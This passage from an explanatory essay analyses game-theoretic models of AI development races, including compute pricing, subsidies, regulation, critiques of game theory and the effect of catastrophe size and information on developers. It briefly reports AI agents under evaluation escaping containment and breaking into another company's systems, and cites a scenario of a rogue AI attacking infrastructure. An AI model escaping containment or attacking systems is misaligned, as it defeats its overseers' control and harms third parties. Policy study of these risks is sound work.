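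A higher price for computing power can make AI safer by slowing everyone down, but Jensen and colleagues find that among equal competitors this happens only if performance grows faster than safety as developers use more computing power. Roughly speaking, the higher price then holds back performance more than it holds back safety. If safety grows faster, a higher price makes a disaster more likely.

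Subsidies have a similar catch. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes. A limited subsidy usually does the most good when it goes to a developer much more concerned about safety than its competitors. Subsidizing one that is only somewhat more concerned often makes disaster more likely. This is plausibly because the subsidy makes the recipient a stronger competitor, and its rivals respond by taking less care over safety. A government would therefore need to know how much more careful the developer it subsidizes is than its rivals, but every applicant would have a reason to exaggerate its concern for safety.

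### Where a rule would do harm

Slowing a race also has a downside if the technology is useful and the danger is small. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when developers left to themselves would be too careless and when they would be too careful. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing well rather than calculate their best strategy.

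Developers in the model earn some income in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Careful developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1, while careless developers move faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything. Some developers play Tit for Tat.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two careless rivals finish in two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much to them per round. They do better than two careful rivals if 1.5 times their chance of avoiding a setback is more than 1, which means a risk of setback below 33 percent. But a careless developer also takes the whole prize from a careful one, so carelessness tends to spread unless the risk is above 78 percent.

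Rules are therefore useful when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, where developers would do better if all were careful but tend to become careless. Above 78 percent, they are careful anyway. Below 33 percent, a rule would make them worse off by slowing them down. With more than two competitors, rules help over a wider range, and developers don't become careful on their own even at high risks.

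In a long race, the prize is remote, so steady income matters more. Careful developers then tend to do better, because a careless one may lose its income if it suffers a setback or someone exposes it. When the risk of a setback is low, developers can even be more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would then raise their average payoff. A rule that suits a race lasting a few years could therefore be harmful in one lasting decades.

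These thresholds should not guide policy on catastrophes, because the worst that can happen to a developer in the model is to end up with nothing, and the model ignores harm to the public. A 30 percent risk that is acceptable for a failed product would be appalling for a disaster that killed millions of people. The results for short races stay the same when the developers share the setback, but that version still leaves out harm to everyone else.

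### Who benefits and who is bound

Critics of regulation often say that it protects the companies that are already ahead. A common limit on speed would tend to preserve their lead, because if everyone slows down equally, nobody catches up. It would also require competitors to coordinate, which competition law usually discourages. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. The coordinated pace in the model maximizes the companies' joint payoff, which excludes both the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' gains from better AI.

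But large companies can also benefit from the absence of rules. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, talk of a race between nations shields these companies from regulation by making demands for accountability look like a threat to the national interest. And if competition adds to the danger, protecting incumbents may make people safer even though it makes them poorer. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two racing companies and 75 percent with three. The objection is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules, but it does not show that limiting speed would fail to reduce the risk.

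The objection that no authority can bind rival states is harder to answer. Suppose Ash's government imposes the fine of 3 from Table 9, but Birch is in another country. Ash holds back and Birch races. Ash gets 3, less than the 5 it would get without the fine, and there is still a 5 percent chance of disaster. A government that cares about its own developer's position will not impose such a rule alone.

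States sometimes keep agreements that nobody can enforce. Stafford and Trager give the example of the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their deployed nuclear warheads to the treaty's limit of about 6,000 each. But such a treaty depends on each side noticing cheating in time, as in the repeated games between Ash and Birch.

A country can do more on its own if it is well ahead. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays AI by no more than a year cuts the risk from 75 to 47 percent. If a country's companies were more than a year ahead of every foreign rival, its government could impose that rule on them and they would still develop AI first.

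## The view that game theory cannot secure safety by itself

Gan's common rule makes AI safer because delay gives researchers time to study safety. If they learned nothing in the extra months, a limit on speed would still slow the companies, but it would only postpone the danger.

Since the 1960s, critics, some of them game theorists, have objected that strategists rely on facts their models cannot supply. They hold that analyzing rivals' choices is not enough to make a technology safe. Scientific American describes a physicist who hopes that game theory "will come to the rescue" and prevent nuclear war, but adds that game theory does not in itself guarantee peace. The critics make six main arguments, each of which modelers can partly answer.

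### An equilibrium is not a safety test

The simplest argument is that an equilibrium describes only what rivals will choose, while the danger of each choice depends on the technology.

Modelers fill this gap with assumptions. Abraham and colleagues include the harm from a catastrophe only if at least one country accelerates, so the danger is zero by definition when both hold back. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team that goes slowly enough is completely safe, and Roussel and colleagues assume that the winner's ASI is completely safe if the winner paused.

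If such an assumption is wrong, the rivals' choices can change too. In Table 2, the chance of disaster was 15 percent if anyone raced and zero if both held back. Suppose instead that even careful development carries a 12 percent chance of disaster, because nobody knows how to control the finished system. Each player then gets 6 − 2.4 = 3.6 if both hold back, while a lone racer still gets 5. Racing becomes the dominant strategy, and the Stag Hunt turns back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A modeler who overestimates how much care reduces the risk may therefore also overestimate how willing rivals are to hold back.

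The argument is weaker when the danger depends on someone choosing to cause it. A nuclear war usually needs someone to start it, so most of the danger is gone if neither state will choose to attack. A ban on AI that everyone obeys also removes the danger of an AI escaping control, because nobody builds one. The argument is strongest when rivals build the technology and hope that care will make it safe.

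Modelers can accept all this. Abraham and colleagues say their model helps policymakers distinguish between risks inherent in the technology and risks that cooperation could remove. In the example above, cooperation could remove 3 percentage points of the danger, but removing the other 12 would take better engineering or a decision not to build.

### Which equilibrium will occur

Nash's definition fits both equilibria of a Stag Hunt equally well, so a government needs some other way to find out whether its rival will race.

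The political theorist Philip Green made this point against the nuclear strategists in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, a 1964 essay that preceded his book *Deadly Logic*. He wrote that when two sides can gain or lose together, there are usually several reasonable solutions, and the sides have to bargain over them. To predict the result, an analyst would need a complete psychological and economic profile of the opponents, which no strategist had.

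Schelling had conceded much of this. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, by the economist Alexander Field (2014), quotes him as saying that the principles of successful play "cannot be derived by purely analytical means". Schelling looked for them in experiments instead. In one, two people separately divided $100 into two shares and got the money only if their divisions matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling thought rival states might settle on equally obvious limits, such as not using nuclear weapons in a limited war. Green objected that the participants shared a culture, risked almost nothing and had no real quarrel. The psychologist Morton Deutsch ran similar experiments in which he made the participants hostile to each other, and tentatively reached the opposite conclusion to Schelling's.

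This argument does not apply to every game. The games in Tables 1 and 9, for example, each have only one equilibrium. Even in a Stag Hunt, game theory shows how much the players must trust each other to choose restraint.

Sometimes game theory also gives a reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, the political scientist Frank Zagare (2018) starts with two nuclear states that have the preferences of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each likes victory best, then peace, then war, then defeat. He then lets a state strike back if its rival attacks first. Each state will strike back because it prefers war to defeat.

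**Table 11. Deterrence when both states can strike back (4 is best, 1 is worst)**

| | South waits, but strikes back if North attacks | South attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **North waits, but strikes back if South attacks** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **North attacks** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Peace and war are both equilibria, but in this game a state loses nothing by waiting. If its rival attacks, the state ends up in the same war whether or not it attacks too. Zagare concludes that rational states had good reason to keep the peace during the Cold War.

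Peace in this model depends on war being equally bad for a state whoever starts it. If a first strike could destroy most of the other side's weapons, a state that expected an attack would do better to attack first, and the reciprocal fear that Schelling described would return. Zagare points to a fuller version of the model in which each side is unsure whether the other would or could retaliate. Peace can survive in that version too, but whether it would survive between real states depends partly on how well their weapons are protected.

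### Technologies with too many players

Kusnezov and Jones (2017), in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?*, raise the more radical possibility that the players never settle into any equilibrium. Kusnezov worked at the US Department of Energy and Jones at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research on nuclear weapons. They describe a treaty negotiation as a joint search for an equilibrium, which negotiators can discover but not create. On this view, a negotiated rule will last only if the underlying situation has an equilibrium.

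Kusnezov and Jones doubt that players' behavior settles down when technologies are becoming cheap and widely available, as hacking tools and gene editing are. They rely on a model of players who learn from experience, which Sanders, Farmer and Galla analyzed in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016). Each player keeps a score for every option and updates it as results come in. A number α, from 0 to 1, measures how quickly players forget old results, and another, β, measures how strongly they favor options with high scores. If β is 0, they choose at random. With *p* players who each have many options, behavior settles down only if α/β is greater than roughly √*p*.

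With α = 0.1, β would have to be below 0.01 for 100 players and below 0.001 for 10,000. Kusnezov and Jones expect people who use hacking tools to remember what worked and repeat it, which means a small α and a large β. These users' behavior would then keep changing unpredictably, whatever rules governments agreed on.

To calm the system, a regulator would have to push β toward zero. This could happen if the regulator made every option about equally unrewarding, or if most players followed ethical standards. Kusnezov and Jones think current proposals for regulating gene editing mainly help ethical people show that they are ethical. They also suggest that small, well-placed interventions might steady a chaotic system, as they can in physics, but do not specify any.

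The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion than the one Kusnezov and Jones draw. They write that a chaotic game may have no Nash equilibrium, but Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one if players may choose at random. In a chaotic game, players who learn in this way do not find the equilibrium. Galla and Farmer had already found endless cycles and chaos with only two players in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), which weakens the contrast that Kusnezov and Jones draw with the Cold War.

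The learning model also treats payoffs as random, because Kusnezov and Jones have no specific information about the players, but a regulator can change payoffs deliberately. If a penalty made one option best whatever the others did, players with a high β would soon choose it, because they respond strongly to fines as well as rewards. The regulator would still have to catch violators, which is hard when thousands of people have the technology. Kusnezov and Jones therefore give a good reason not to copy nuclear treaties without thought, but they do not prove that regulation must fail.

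### Numbers that nobody has measured

Equilibria depend on payoffs and probabilities, and nobody has measured these for a technology that does not exist yet. If plausible guesses fall on both sides of a threshold where the equilibrium changes, a model cannot settle what a government should do.

For Ash and Birch, with a winner's advantage of 8 and a loss of 20 from disaster, mutual restraint was stable if racing carried more than a 10 percent chance of disaster. In general, the threshold is 0.25 times the winner's advantage, divided by the loss from disaster. If each of these values could be half or double what we assumed, the threshold could be as low as 2.5 percent (0.25 × 4/40) or as high as 40 percent (0.25 × 16/10). Even if we knew that the chance of disaster was 15 percent, we could not tell whether Ash and Birch were in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt.

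The factors modelers leave out can affect the result as much as the numbers they choose. Abraham and colleagues regard Chicken as unrealistic for AGI, partly because it arises in their model only if the more careful country is more likely to win. But they also assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Without that assumption, the game in Table 3 is Chicken even though the racer is still more likely to win.

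Green accused the strategists of using figures to hide their ignorance. His main target was Herman Kahn, who argued that the United States could survive a nuclear war if it prepared properly. Green noted that, at different points, Kahn put the deaths from a likely attack at anywhere from 2 million to 90 million. Kahn also admitted that he had not studied how the effects of a war would interact. He was confident that a country could handle radioactivity, physical destruction or mass casualties separately, but had doubts about all three together.

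Green did not believe anyone could put a useful number on national survival. He added that values and expectations change each other during a conflict, so the players may not know which game they are in until it is over.

Some results survive this criticism because they need very few numbers. Table 11 contains only each state's ranking of the outcomes, with no probabilities. Other results hold for any plausible numbers. For example, a larger winner's advantage always raises the level of danger at which Ash and Birch will race. But some advice reverses when the numbers change. A government cannot use Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model to decide whether to restrict chips unless it knows the number of firms above which more computing power makes AGI more dangerous.

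People who argue without a model still have to guess. A minister who says that a country must race because its rival will is guessing at payoffs and a probability. Writing those guesses down in a model lets other people challenge them.

### Disasters that nobody chose

Game theorists usually treat a state or a company as a single player that chooses its best strategy. Real states and companies are made up of people who disagree, misread information and make mistakes. If a mistake can cause a disaster, the disaster can happen even though no player's strategy called for it.

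Green described the American government as a battlefield between rival ideas of the national interest. Its information could also be badly wrong, as with the "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles that many Americans feared in the late 1950s. He argued that deterrence requires most decision-makers in every major nuclear power to pursue its particular goals rationally most of the time, and to know what they need to know. He saw no evidence that they would.

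Jervis had used game theory to explain the security dilemma, but he thought some strategists relied on it too much. Zagare quotes him as saying that many of Schelling's recommendations were "contrary to common sense" and that the superpowers had not behaved "like reckless teenagers" in a game of Chicken. Leaders can therefore depart from the theory by being more cautious than it implies, as well as by making mistakes.

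Zagare sees a deeper problem in Schelling's account of deterrence, which assumes that leaders are rational when a threat deters them but may be irrational when they have to carry one out. If an analyst can switch between the two assumptions, no behavior could prove the account wrong.

Mistakes can also break an agreement that would otherwise last. Suppose Ash and Birch are both holding back under grim trigger, so each will race forever if it sees the other race. Each month, each company has a 1 percent chance that some employees will break the agreement without the directors' knowledge. The chance that restraint survives for five years is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30 percent, even though neither company ever decides to cheat. The threat of permanent punishment strongly deters deliberate cheating, but it also means that an accidental breach can start a race that never ends.

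Game theorists can include mistakes in their models and look for more forgiving strategies. If Birch and Ash each responded to a breach by racing for only one month, they could expect about one breach and one month of retaliation in five years. However, the milder threat might no longer deter deliberate cheating. Schelling's account of brinkmanship gives accidents a larger role, because the threat works through the chance of an accidental war. But a modeler still has to learn from real organizations how often mistakes happen.

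### When talk of a race helps to start one

People act according to the game they think they are playing, so in a Stag Hunt, persuading leaders that their rivals are racing can help start a race.

In Table 2, Ash should hold back only if it thinks Birch is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose Ash puts the probability at 70 percent. It expects a payoff of 4.5 from holding back and 4.4 from racing, so it holds back. Then its directors read that the industry is racing, and lower their estimate to 60 percent. Ash now expects 4.0 from holding back and 4.2 from racing, so it races. When Birch finds out, it races too, and what the directors read becomes true. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same news would not change Ash's decision, because Ash would race anyway.

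Von Neumann called for an immediate attack on the Soviet Union because he was certain that nuclear war would come. If the government had followed his advice, the attack would have made his prediction come true. According to Field, Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered a preventive or pre-emptive attack, but neither would approve an unprovoked one. Field adds that supporters of a first strike could make their case whatever the military balance. They could argue that a stronger state should strike to destroy the enemy's weapons, and that a weaker one should strike before it loses its own.

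Field holds game theory partly responsible. He believes the two superpowers were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which purely self-interested players have to attack, so following the theory would have been catastrophic, and the war it predicted never happened. Zagare replies that there is little evidence that von Neumann saw the Cold War this way. More importantly, players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have no reason to hurry, because they gain nothing by moving first. Moving first does help a player in Chicken, so Zagare thinks that if von Neumann had any game in mind, it was probably Chicken.

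Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and game theorist, thought that nuclear strategists had chosen the wrong game. His book *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) criticizes theories of rational decision and the pitfalls of strategic thinking. According to *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?* (Burns, 1965), it then pleads for "ideological disarmament" between the superpowers. A 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books explains his main objection, which was that strategists treated the rivalry as a zero-sum game, in which each side tries to do as well as it can without regard for the other. Rapoport thought this might suit an all-out war, but not relations in peacetime. He also suspected that the theory's apparent neutrality concealed moral assumptions, and that it was popular partly because it helped make war seem normal again.

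Game theory does not require any of this. Payoffs can include concern for other people, and Schelling had already turned from zero-sum games to games with common interests. But Rapoport's criticism applies to whoever draws up the payoff table. If the only options in it are racing and holding back, the analysis cannot lead to a third. Green similarly complained that Kahn took civil defense seriously but treated disarmament with contempt.

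In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) apply the argument to AI. They consider the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, and warn that developers may cut corners on safety and that conflict may become more likely. They accept that talk of a race also reflects real changes, as companies were competing for a limited number of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for leadership in AI.

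Some people who promote the idea of an AI race with China also benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the largest technology companies promote the idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

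Researchers can add to this effect without meaning to. Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral, and it allows for a Stag Hunt as well as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their paper's title mentions only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The same mechanism can also encourage restraint. If leaders learn that mutual restraint could be stable, they have a reason to look for evidence that their rivals would hold back too. And if the rivals are already racing, staying silent about the race will not stop them.

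### Insufficient but not useless

These arguments show that game theory is not enough to make a technology safe. Field goes further, arguing that game theory based on self-regarding players offers little guidance about conflict of any kind. Zagare answers that a flawed model no more discredits game theory than the collapse of a badly designed bridge discredits engineering.

Rapoport took a position between the two. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, he called the limitations of game theory as a guide to rational decisions in conflict "insuperable". But he compared game theory to psychology, which can help people understand themselves without showing them how to get what they want. He also kept using simple games in the classroom to generate ideas about peace, according to the political scientist Erika Simpson, who credits him with Tit for Tat, the program that won Axelrod's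 tournaments.

Models are particularly good at showing that an argument does not work. In Table 1, both developers race even though neither wants a disaster, which is a counterexample to the claim that AI developers will be careful because none of them wants one. Table 6 is a counterexample to the claim that a country must race because losing would be terrible, since mutual restraint remains stable there however terrible it is to lose. One consistent example is enough to show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, even if nobody has measured the payoffs. Showing that a policy would make people safe is much harder, because the assumptions also have to be true of the real technology and the people who control it.

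Modelers often acknowledge this themselves. Abraham and colleagues list eleven ways to change their assumptions. For example, one country might value the prize more than the other or be better able to shift the danger onto others. A bigger prize might come with a bigger danger, more than two rivals might compete, and AGI might never arrive. They warn that such changes could alter the game and the strategies countries choose.

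## Does a larger catastrophe make rivals more careful?

The case for restraint depends heavily on what a model assumes about the danger. A large enough danger makes restraint stable in the models of Abraham, Roussel and their colleagues, and of Fudenberg and Koh, and in the last two models it can end the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan concludes instead that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI, and that a larger one widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss.

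### Why the cost of ruin cancels

In Tan's game, the first of two rivals to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each rival D. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − *I*
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is worth as much as following. The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, because a player that waits suffers the disaster too. When we set the payoffs equal, it cancels, which leaves

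V = *I*/((1 − 2S)π).

In the earlier liability example, where deployment cost 10 and carried a 20 percent chance of a disaster costing each rival 100, this threshold was 12.5. If the AI is worth 20, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −20. Leading is better than following, although each would get 0 if nobody deployed.

The leader's own expected payoff is positive only if the AI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here from 12.5 to 37.5, the "suicide region". If each rival would lose 1,000 in the disaster, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5.

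The rivals deploy at 12.5 in both cases, so a worse disaster does not make anyone deploy sooner, but it raises the leader's expected loss at that point from 20 to 200. When there are too many firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they similarly race for something with a negative expected value.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not attack can expect to survive. The losses from war therefore count only against attacking, so a worse war makes a state less willing to attack. With the same numbers, and a first strike that works 80 percent of the time, a state would attack only for a prize worth more than 37.5 if a failed strike meant a loss of 100, and more than 262.5 if the loss were 1,000.

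### Whether the rival is certain to race

The contrast arises because Tan's nuclear state expects peace if it doesn't attack, while his AI developer expects its rival to deploy if it waits. Tan defends the assumption about AI by saying that his game begins when the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is the default. He says Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins.

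The two models agree about a rival that is certain to race. In the game between Ash and Birch, which follows Abraham and colleagues, the danger is the same with one racer or two. The loss from disaster therefore affects Ash's choice only if Birch might hold back.

The same is true of Tan's numbers. Suppose the AI is worth 20, and a developer thinks its rival might never deploy. Deploying gives the developer −14 whatever the rival intended. Waiting gives it 0 if the rival holds back and −20 if the rival deploys, so waiting is better if the rival is more than 30 percent likely to hold back. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000, deploying gives −194 and waiting gives either 0 or −200, so waiting is better if the rival is more than 3 percent likely to hold back. A worse disaster can therefore deter a developer even in this game, unless it is almost sure that its rival will deploy.

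Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if others did. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers fit a Stag Hunt better than a Prisoner's Dilemma, though they were not commitments. They also don't show how likely each man thinks it is that the others would stop.

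### How much danger a second racer adds

Invented numbers can illustrate what happens when the rival does race. Suppose that, disaster aside, a developer gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, and that it loses C if disaster occurs. The chance of disaster is zero if neither races, 15 percent if one does and 20 percent if both do.

If the rival holds back, racing gains 1 and adds 15 percentage points of danger, so it is worthwhile only if 0.15C is less than 1, or C is below about 6.7. If the rival races, joining it still gains 1 but adds only 5 points of danger, so it is worthwhile until C reaches 20. Racing is therefore dominant when C is below about 6.7, and restraint is dominant when C is above 20. Between those values, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria.

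The upper threshold depends on how much danger the second racer adds.

**Table 12. When to hold back against a racing rival (illustration)**

| Chance of disaster if one races | Chance if both race | Added by the second racer | Holding back is better if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 0 points | No value is high enough |
| 15% | 16% | 1 point | 100 |
| 15% | 20% | 5 points | 20 |
| 15% | 30% | 15 points | 6.7 |

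In Tan's result, shown in the first row, C does not affect a developer's reply to a racing rival, so no catastrophe is bad enough to make a developer hold back alone. In the last row, a bad enough catastrophe ends the race even if neither side trusts the other. Roussel and colleagues' model falls between these cases, because a state that pauses may still win with a safe AI and so removes some of the danger on its own.

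Which row fits real developers depends partly on whether their accidents would have the same causes. Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* studies threats that can strike only once and whose risk depends on what others do, such as failures of airline security. In an example from Wharton Magazine's *at risk*, the bomb that destroyed a Pan Am flight over Scotland in 1988 had come from a connecting airline with weaker security. An airline has less reason to pay for careful screening if a bomb can reach its planes through a careless partner.

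Suppose each of two racing developers has an independent 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. The second developer then adds 12.75 percentage points to the total risk, and holding back alone is worthwhile if C is above about 7.8. If each has a 90 percent chance, the second adds only 9 points, and the threshold rises to about 11. A very likely disaster can therefore weaken the case for holding back alone, because the rival will probably cause it anyway. If both developers use the same flawed methods and would fail together, the second adds almost no risk. But if the second developer's presence makes the first hurry, the second may add more risk than its own work creates.

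A developer may even believe that its own racing makes the world safer. Tan shows that the harm from a disaster then affects the decision again, but greater harm makes the developer deploy sooner. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm, the developer deploys when its AI is worth 6.25 instead of 12.5. If the harm would be 200, it deploys at once. Tan thinks this reasoning helps explain why Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI. If both rivals reason this way, at least one of them is wrong about who is safer.

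One player's restraint can also reduce the danger by changing what its rival does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends only on the more advanced firm and disappears when both firms stop. Suppose a firm's profits would grow by 10 percent a year if it advanced while its rival stood still. Once the hazard rate is above 10 percent a year, a firm would rather stop than advance alone. A firm that stops at that point can therefore expect its rival to stop too. This requires each firm to see immediately that the other has stopped, and to trust the other to act rationally.

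The models therefore differ mainly in how much one player's choice changes the total danger, either directly or through its rival's response. Accident investigations would help to measure the direct effect. If serious failures at different companies had the same technical cause, a second racer would probably add little danger. To measure the rival's response, researchers could examine whether competitors slow down when one developer delays a release. Gan's model predicts that they slow down somewhat, but this result is calculated from the model and not drawn from observations of real developers.

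It would also help to know how quickly extra time makes AI safer. Tan assumes that the chance of disaster falls steadily with research time. If the chance is 20 percent, extending the research time by a tenth would reduce it to about 17 percent. If each rival would lose 1,000 in a disaster, that delay would be worth about 30 to each of them. Tan's threshold leaves out this benefit because it compares leading and following at the same moment. If one developer's restraint delayed the first deployment, the loss from a disaster would no longer cancel out of the comparison.

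### Whether a smaller disaster would serve as a warning

Tan doubts that a limited disaster would frighten AI developers into cooperating before a worse one occurs, as many people who worry about AI hope. His examples of these "warning shots" include an AI trader that sets off a financial crash and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. He argues that rivals might conclude from these events that a global catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but they would keep racing because the cost of a catastrophe cancels out in their decisions. A developer that thought itself safer than its rival would even speed up. He thinks a warning would work only if it was severe enough to bring in rules that changed the payoffs.

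Tan deduces this from his model and does not test it against past disasters. He also assumes that a warning changes only the estimated cost of a catastrophe. An accident is often better evidence of a catastrophe's likelihood than of its cost, since it shows that developers control their systems less well than they believed. If an accident lowered the estimated chance of a safe AI from 80 to 50 percent, Tan's formula would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 20, because the winner would be less likely to get anything for its investment. That would delay deployment, but not by nearly enough, because if a disaster would cost each rival 100, the leader would expect a loss from deploying any AI worth less than 120.

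A warning can also reduce how much trust restraint requires. In the illustration where the second racer adds 5 points of danger, racing is dominant if both developers estimate C at 5. If an accident raises their estimates to 10, mutual restraint becomes stable, but each developer should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If the accident raises their estimates to 15, a 17 percent likelihood is enough. A public accident may be especially useful because each developer knows that the other has seen it.

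*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical story in which a rogue AI attacks critical infrastructure and causes hundreds of deaths. Governments shut it down, recognize the attack as a sign of worse to come, and agree to limit the size of new training runs. This response is plausible, but the story is not evidence that governments would respond this way.

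Apart from Tan's cancellation, past accidents give reason to doubt that a larger potential catastrophe makes rivals more careful. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how organizations learn to treat warning signs as normal. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the seals of its booster rockets. Each safe flight made the next easier to approve, until those who wanted a delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Even a fatal accident may not prompt enough caution to prevent another. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after faulty sensor data led its software to push the nose down repeatedly, and a second crashed in the same way five months later.

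If AI companies behave like this, warnings may fail because nobody revises an estimate. Barkett and colleagues argue that each AI model released without a catastrophe makes stricter standards for the next one harder to defend. However, they chose three cases that ended in disaster and had been thoroughly investigated. As they acknowledge, such cases show how organizations come to ignore warnings, but not how often ignoring them leads to failure.

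*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that developers who take a warning seriously may still be unable to solve a hard technical problem. It argues that early warnings are better because they are easier to contain and leave more time for research. It also argues that warnings are likely to become rarer as AI systems become more capable, even if the methods for controlling them have not improved enough. A long period without accidents could therefore be misleading.

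*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question which past warnings led to effective change, and why. A recent incident may help to answer it. In July 2026, according to an OpenAI report cited by Barkett and colleagues, AI agents undergoing evaluation escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei called for slower development two months later, but the timing alone does not show that the incident prompted his call. To test Tan's prediction, researchers would need to find out which developers slowed down after the incident and why. A developer that slowed because it had learned how hard its systems were to control would count against the prediction, while one that slowed only because a government had made it liable would fit it.

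## Does it help to know how far a rival has got?

Learning how close its rivals are can lead a developer to slow down or speed up. If Ash learns that its rival Birch is two years behind, it can spend longer on tests and still stay ahead, but if Birch is only a month behind, Ash may skip tests it had planned.

### What two teams do with the news

In the race between teams with capability *c* and safety *s*, the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. So far, the teams have not known any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know every team's capability (public information). Table 13 applies their formulas to two teams.

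**Table 13. Chance of disaster with two teams**

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

With private information, weak teams are the most reckless. A weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, so its carelessness will seldom cause a disaster, and it has little to lose by cutting safety. In equilibrium, a team with capability *c* chooses safety *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. In the first row, *s* is *c*/2. The stronger team always wins, and on average it has two-thirds of the maximum capability, or 1.33. Its average safety is therefore 0.67, and the chance of disaster is 33 percent.

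With public information, only the leader's advantage, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake by choosing a level just over Δ lower. Overtaking gives the laggard a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard doesn't overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, capped at 1. In the first row, the leader can be completely safe only if its advantage is at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time.

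The second row halves both μ and *e*, and private information becomes more dangerous than public information. With public information, leads are typically half as large, but a leader needs only half the lead to be equally safe, so the risk stays at 42 percent. With private information, capabilities are half as large, but 1 + *e* falls only from 2 to 1.5, so average safety drops from 0.67 to 0.44 and the risk rises to 56 percent.

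When capability matters much more than risk-taking, as in the third row, private information is safer again. With private information, a disaster requires both teams to have a capability below 2, which happens 4 percent of the time. With public information, their capabilities need only be within 1 of each other, which happens 19 percent of the time.

Ignorance is safest in every case, because a team that knows nothing cannot find out that it is weak or that the race is close. But the zeros in the first two rows are borderline. If μ in the first row were 1.8 instead of 2, the three risks would be 10, 40 and 45 percent.

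Real developers know something about their own work, so the practical choice is whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

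In that model, a team with even the slightest advantage is certain to win. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose capability minus safety exceeds its rival's by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 5, and 98 percent if it is 20. The original model is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

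Luck makes it less dangerous to discover that a race is close. Suppose two states with enmity of 1 learn that they are exactly equal. In the original model, they take no precautions. When luck plays a part, they choose a safety level of 2/*m* if *m* is above 2, so the chance of disaster is 90 percent when *m* is 20 and 50 percent when it is 4. Disaster is more likely when *m* is 20 because cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, compared with only 1 when *m* is 4.

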